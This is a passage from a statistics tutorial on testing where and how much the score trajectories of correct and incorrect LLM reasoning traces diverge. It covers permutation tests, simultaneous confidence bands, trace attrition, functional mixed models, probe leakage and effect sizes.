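| Maximum statistic | 44 late | 46 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | 22 late | 49 | 32.3% |

All five methods usually detect the signal late because it starts small and takes time to rise above the noise. The delay depends on the amount of data. With 150 trials per condition instead of 50, the cluster method's median error fell from 34 to 18 milliseconds.

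This can create a false difference in timing between two models. Suppose correct and incorrect traces start to diverge at token 1,000 in both models, and the gap grows by 0.01 per hundred tokens. With a threshold of 3.3 standard errors, the divergence becomes significant around token 1,165 if the standard error is 0.005 and around token 1,330 if it is 0.01. The model with fewer mixed questions would seem to diverge later. An analyst who cares about the starting point should estimate it directly, for example with a change-point method. Resampling questions, and then traces within them, gives a confidence interval for that estimate.

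*Interval-wise testing for functional data* (Pini and Vantini, 2017) introduces another way to locate a difference. The method runs a permutation test on every interval of the axis and on everything outside each interval. A point's adjusted p-value is the largest p-value among the tested regions that contain it. If the groups don't differ anywhere in an interval, the chance of marking the whole interval as significant is at most 5%.

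Pini and Vantini applied this to daily temperatures at 35 Canadian weather stations in four climate regions. An overall test found significant differences between every pair of regions. Interval-wise testing found a significant difference between the Atlantic and Pacific regions only from January 13 to March 16. But to be detected, a brief difference has to be significant in every interval that contains it, including the whole axis, so the test would probably miss a 20-token burst in a window of 4,000 tokens.

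A global envelope shows the result of a permutation test as a band on a plot. The observed curve leaves the band at some point exactly when the test rejects. Myllymäki, Mrkvička and colleagues (2013), in *Global envelope tests for spatial processes*, rank the observed and simulated curves together at every position, and treat a curve as extreme if it ranks very high or very low at any of them.

Ties are a practical problem with ranks. With 2,000 curves and 400 independent bins, about 660 curves, a third of the total, would be the highest or lowest in at least one bin. These would all tie as most extreme, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. The R package *GET* (Myllymäki and Mrkvička, 2019), which implements these tests, includes several ways to break the ties. It also includes an envelope based on a maximum statistic scaled by the standard deviation, which is close to the test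 described above, and a constant-width envelope, which generally has less power.

A simultaneous confidence band also shows the size of the difference. A 95% band covers the whole true curve in 95% of studies, whereas an ordinary interval has that coverage only at one chosen token. The analyst can build a band by bootstrapping questions, saving the largest standardized error along each resampled curve, and using the 95th percentile of these errors to set the band's width. *Quantifying Time-Varying Physical Activity Intervention Effects via Functional Regression* (2026) uses this approach with 300 resamples, which leaves only about 15 values above the 95th percentile to estimate it from.

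Liebl and Reimherr (2019), in *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters*, replace the resampling with a formula. In its simplest version, the band extends $u$ standard errors on each side, where

$$\Phi(-u) + \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{2\pi}\int \tau(t)\,dt = 0.025.$$

$\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and $\tau(t)$ is the roughness of the estimate, meaning the standard deviation of the slope of its standardized error. In a window of 4,000 tokens, the integral of $\tau$ is about 10 if the errors change over a scale of 400 tokens and about 40 if they change over 100. The band then extends 2.91 standard errors to each side of the estimate in the first case and 3.33 in the second, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. Using smaller bins doesn't change these multipliers, because roughness is a property of the curve.

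In simulations with 15 curves, these bands had a false-positive rate of 3.4–5.1%, compared with 9–12% for an established bootstrap band and about 3% for interval-wise testing. A more flexible version spreads the risk of error evenly along the axis, so a reader can also interpret part of the band, such as the first 1,000 tokens.

Their formula doesn't require estimating the correlation between distant tokens, so it works with curves that are only partly observed. But the band shows uncertainty around the estimated mean, so if attrition has biased that mean, even a narrow band will be centered on the wrong curve.

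### The thinning tail

At late tokens, many questions no longer have running traces in both groups. Suppose the difference between groups has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, and 400 questions contribute at token 1,000 but only 25 at token 6,000. The standard error of the mean difference then rises from 0.005 to 0.02.

If the analyst compares raw differences along the curve, chance differences in the tail will determine the threshold. It will be at least 0.04, because the threshold for even a single tail bin is about two of that bin's standard errors. The test would then miss an early difference of 0.03, although it is six standard errors from zero. Dividing the difference in each bin by its standard error, called studentizing, fixes this as long as the standard error is reliable.

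A statistic from five questions exceeds 4 by chance 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.006% for one from a very large sample. A few bins with that few questions at the end of the axis would raise the threshold for all the others.

The analyst should therefore end the window at the last token where a minimum number of questions, perhaps 50, still have running traces in both groups. This rule uses the lengths and labels of the traces but not their scores. It also works with reversing whole difference curves, because swapping a question's two groups doesn't change whether both have running traces.

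Even inside that window, later bins can include fewer questions, so the average difference may change only because the questions have changed. Using the same questions in every bin avoids this. Using only traces that last the whole window also keeps the traces the same, but the conclusion then applies only to traces at least that long.

### A significant result may reflect endings alone

The hypothesis that justifies shuffling the data in a permutation test is broader than the equality of two means, which is how it is often described. *Neural and cardiorespiratory responses in vocalization and slow breathing* gives the hypothesis as all the data coming from the same probability distribution. Popov (2022), answering a question about *Cluster-based permutation tests on pre-defined time windows*, notes the consequence that if any part of the data isn't interchangeable between conditions, the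 data as a whole aren't either.

A permutation test shuffles the group labels among whole traces, so each trace's scores and length stay together. The null hypothesis is therefore that the two groups have the same joint distribution of scores and lengths, which is false even if the groups differ only in length.

This can mislead, as the running example shows. Suppose each of the 200 traces answers a different question. At token 1,500, the still-running mean is 0.52 in A (50 traces) and 0.40 in B (80 traces). The difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so a permutation test would very probably reject the null hypothesis. The rejection would be correct, because the joint distributions differ. But no trace's score changed after token 200, so a paper reporting that "the trajectories diverge late in reasoning" would be wrong about why the groups differ.

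Studentizing makes a test of means less sensitive to differences in spread, but it doesn't help here because the means of the still-running traces do differ. Rescaling to fractions of the trace doesn't help either, since it created its own false difference between A and B.

### Reporting endings and trajectories separately

The remedy is to report two tests, one for when traces end and one for what the scores do.

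A test of whether the two groups' traces end at different lengths can use the largest gap between their survival curves or the difference in restricted mean length, with group labels again shuffled by question. If the groups are different prompts or models, each group should have separate cumulative incidence curves for traces that end in correct and incorrect answers. If the groups are correct and incorrect traces, the comparison covers only traces that finished, and the report should state how many hit the length cap.

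The test for trajectories uses the estimand chosen at the start. In the running example, the two tests would give:

| Test | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traces that end by token 1,000 | 50% | 20% | Differs by 4.7 standard errors |
| Change in score from token 500 to token 1,500, within traces that reach 1,500 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The results would show that A makes traces end sooner and that the scores of the longer traces stay level in both conditions. A test of the level at token 1,500 instead would still find a difference unless it compared easy and hard traces separately.

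If either result alone would support the paper's main claim, each test should use a threshold of 2.5%, so that the chance of any false positive is at most 5%. Alternatively, researchers can choose one of the two as the main test in advance.

### Functional mixed models

Functional mixed models handle several variables at once, such as outcome, difficulty and prompt, more easily than permutation tests do. *A statistical framework for analysis of trial-level temporal dynamics in fiber photometry* (Loewinger, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents software for fitting these models to data from experiments that record brain activity in mice as light from sensors. The data have the same structure as reasoning traces, because each mouse produces many curves just as each question produces many traces.

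Their method fits an ordinary mixed model at each time point, smooths the estimated coefficients along the curve, and calculates joint 95% intervals for the whole curve. Written for traces, a suitable model is

$$s_{qi}(t) = \beta_0(t) + \gamma_{0q}(t) + \big[\beta_1(t) + \gamma_{1q}(t)\big]\,c_{qi} + \varepsilon_{qi}(t),$$

where $c_{qi}$ is again 1 for a correct trace. The average difference between correct and incorrect traces is $\beta_1(t)$, and $\gamma_{1q}(t)$ lets the difference vary between questions. Leaving out $\gamma_{1q}(t)$ would cause the same kind of false positives as shuffling individual traces. *Hippocampal input-driven plasticity of prefrontal interneurons reveals a circuit basis* uses this form to compare correct with incorrect trials in mice.

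Loewinger and colleagues reanalyzed a study that had reported that a dopamine response grew as mice received more rewards. The original analysis pooled trials from all sessions. The response rose from one session to the next but fell within most sessions. Pooling reasoning traces across questions can reverse a trend in the same way.

In another experiment from that study, the original analysis averaged the signal over the two seconds after a cue and found no significant change when the reward came later. The curve-based model found a significant drop starting about half a second after the cue. Averaging had combined this drop with a small, nonsignificant rise just before it. In simulations, the model's joint intervals had close to their intended 95% coverage, and the model detected effects more often than tests on the averaged signal did.

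The models fitted at late tokens still use only the traces that reach those tokens, so the joint intervals don't correct for attrition. Loewinger and colleagues suggest variables that change within a trial could help extend the method to trials of different lengths.

A bootstrap that resamples whole questions is also a useful check on the model's standard errors. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model with a random intercept for each group assumes equal correlation between all members of the group. When that assumption holds, the model's standard errors match clustered standard errors, so a disagreement may mean the assumption is wrong.

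### Vectors and layers

Testing whole hidden states takes more care than testing one score. The distance between the average hidden states of correct and incorrect traces, plotted at each token, is positive even when both groups come from the same distribution, because noise adds up across thousands of coordinates.

With 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard error of 0.01, the expected distance is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.64$. If the number of questions falls from 400 to 25 along the axis, the expected distance grows to 2.56. The plot would show the two groups moving steadily apart even though only the sample size had changed.

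The analyst can remove this bias by splitting the questions into two random halves, calculating the average difference vector in each half, and taking the dot product of the two averages. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it adds nothing to the dot product, which therefore estimates the squared distance. The analyst can still test for a difference by reversing signs one question at a time, flipping that question's differences at every coordinate and token together.

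Mixed-model software is less helpful here. *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024) compares a single model of both hip and knee movement with a separate model for each. The separate models were much faster to fit, but they don't provide bands that cover the hip and knee jointly. Hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so most analysts will need to reduce them to a few scores first.

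If one of those scores comes from a probe trained to distinguish correct from incorrect traces, the training and test sets can't share questions. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can separate almost any 1,000 traces perfectly, even with random labels, so its scores on its training traces would differ significantly between groups even if the activations were unrelated to correctness. The split has to be by question because a second trace from a training question isn't independent of the training data.

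The same rule applies to choosing a layer. If the groups don't differ and an analyst tests 36 layers at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 84% when the tests are independent. Neighboring layers are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The analyst can choose the layer on half of the questions and test it on the other half, or test every layer and take the maximum test statistic over both layers and tokens in each permutation.

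### How large is the difference?

With thousands of traces, a tiny difference can be highly significant. Suppose each of 500 questions has 16 correct and 16 incorrect traces, scores within a question have a standard deviation of 0.1, and correct traces score 0.01 higher on average on every question. The difference is about six standard errors. But in a random pair of one correct and one incorrect trace from the same question, the correct trace would have the higher score only 53% of the time.

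A report should give the difference in the score's own units, with its simultaneous confidence band, and the within-question AUROC. It should also say whether the score still helps distinguish the groups once trace length is known. The largest difference along the curve is a poor summary because picking the peak tends to pick a bin where noise inflated the estimate. An average over a window chosen in advance avoids this problem.

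The band is just as useful when no difference is significant. A band from −0.005 to 0.005 rules out any difference large enough to matter, while one from −0.1 to 0.1 rules out very little.

Searching a whole curve also requires more questions than testing one token. If the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.06 and its true average is 0.02, a test at one chosen token needs about 70 mixed questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the threshold of 3.33 from the rougher curve above, the same chance of detecting it at that token requires about 157 mixed questions.
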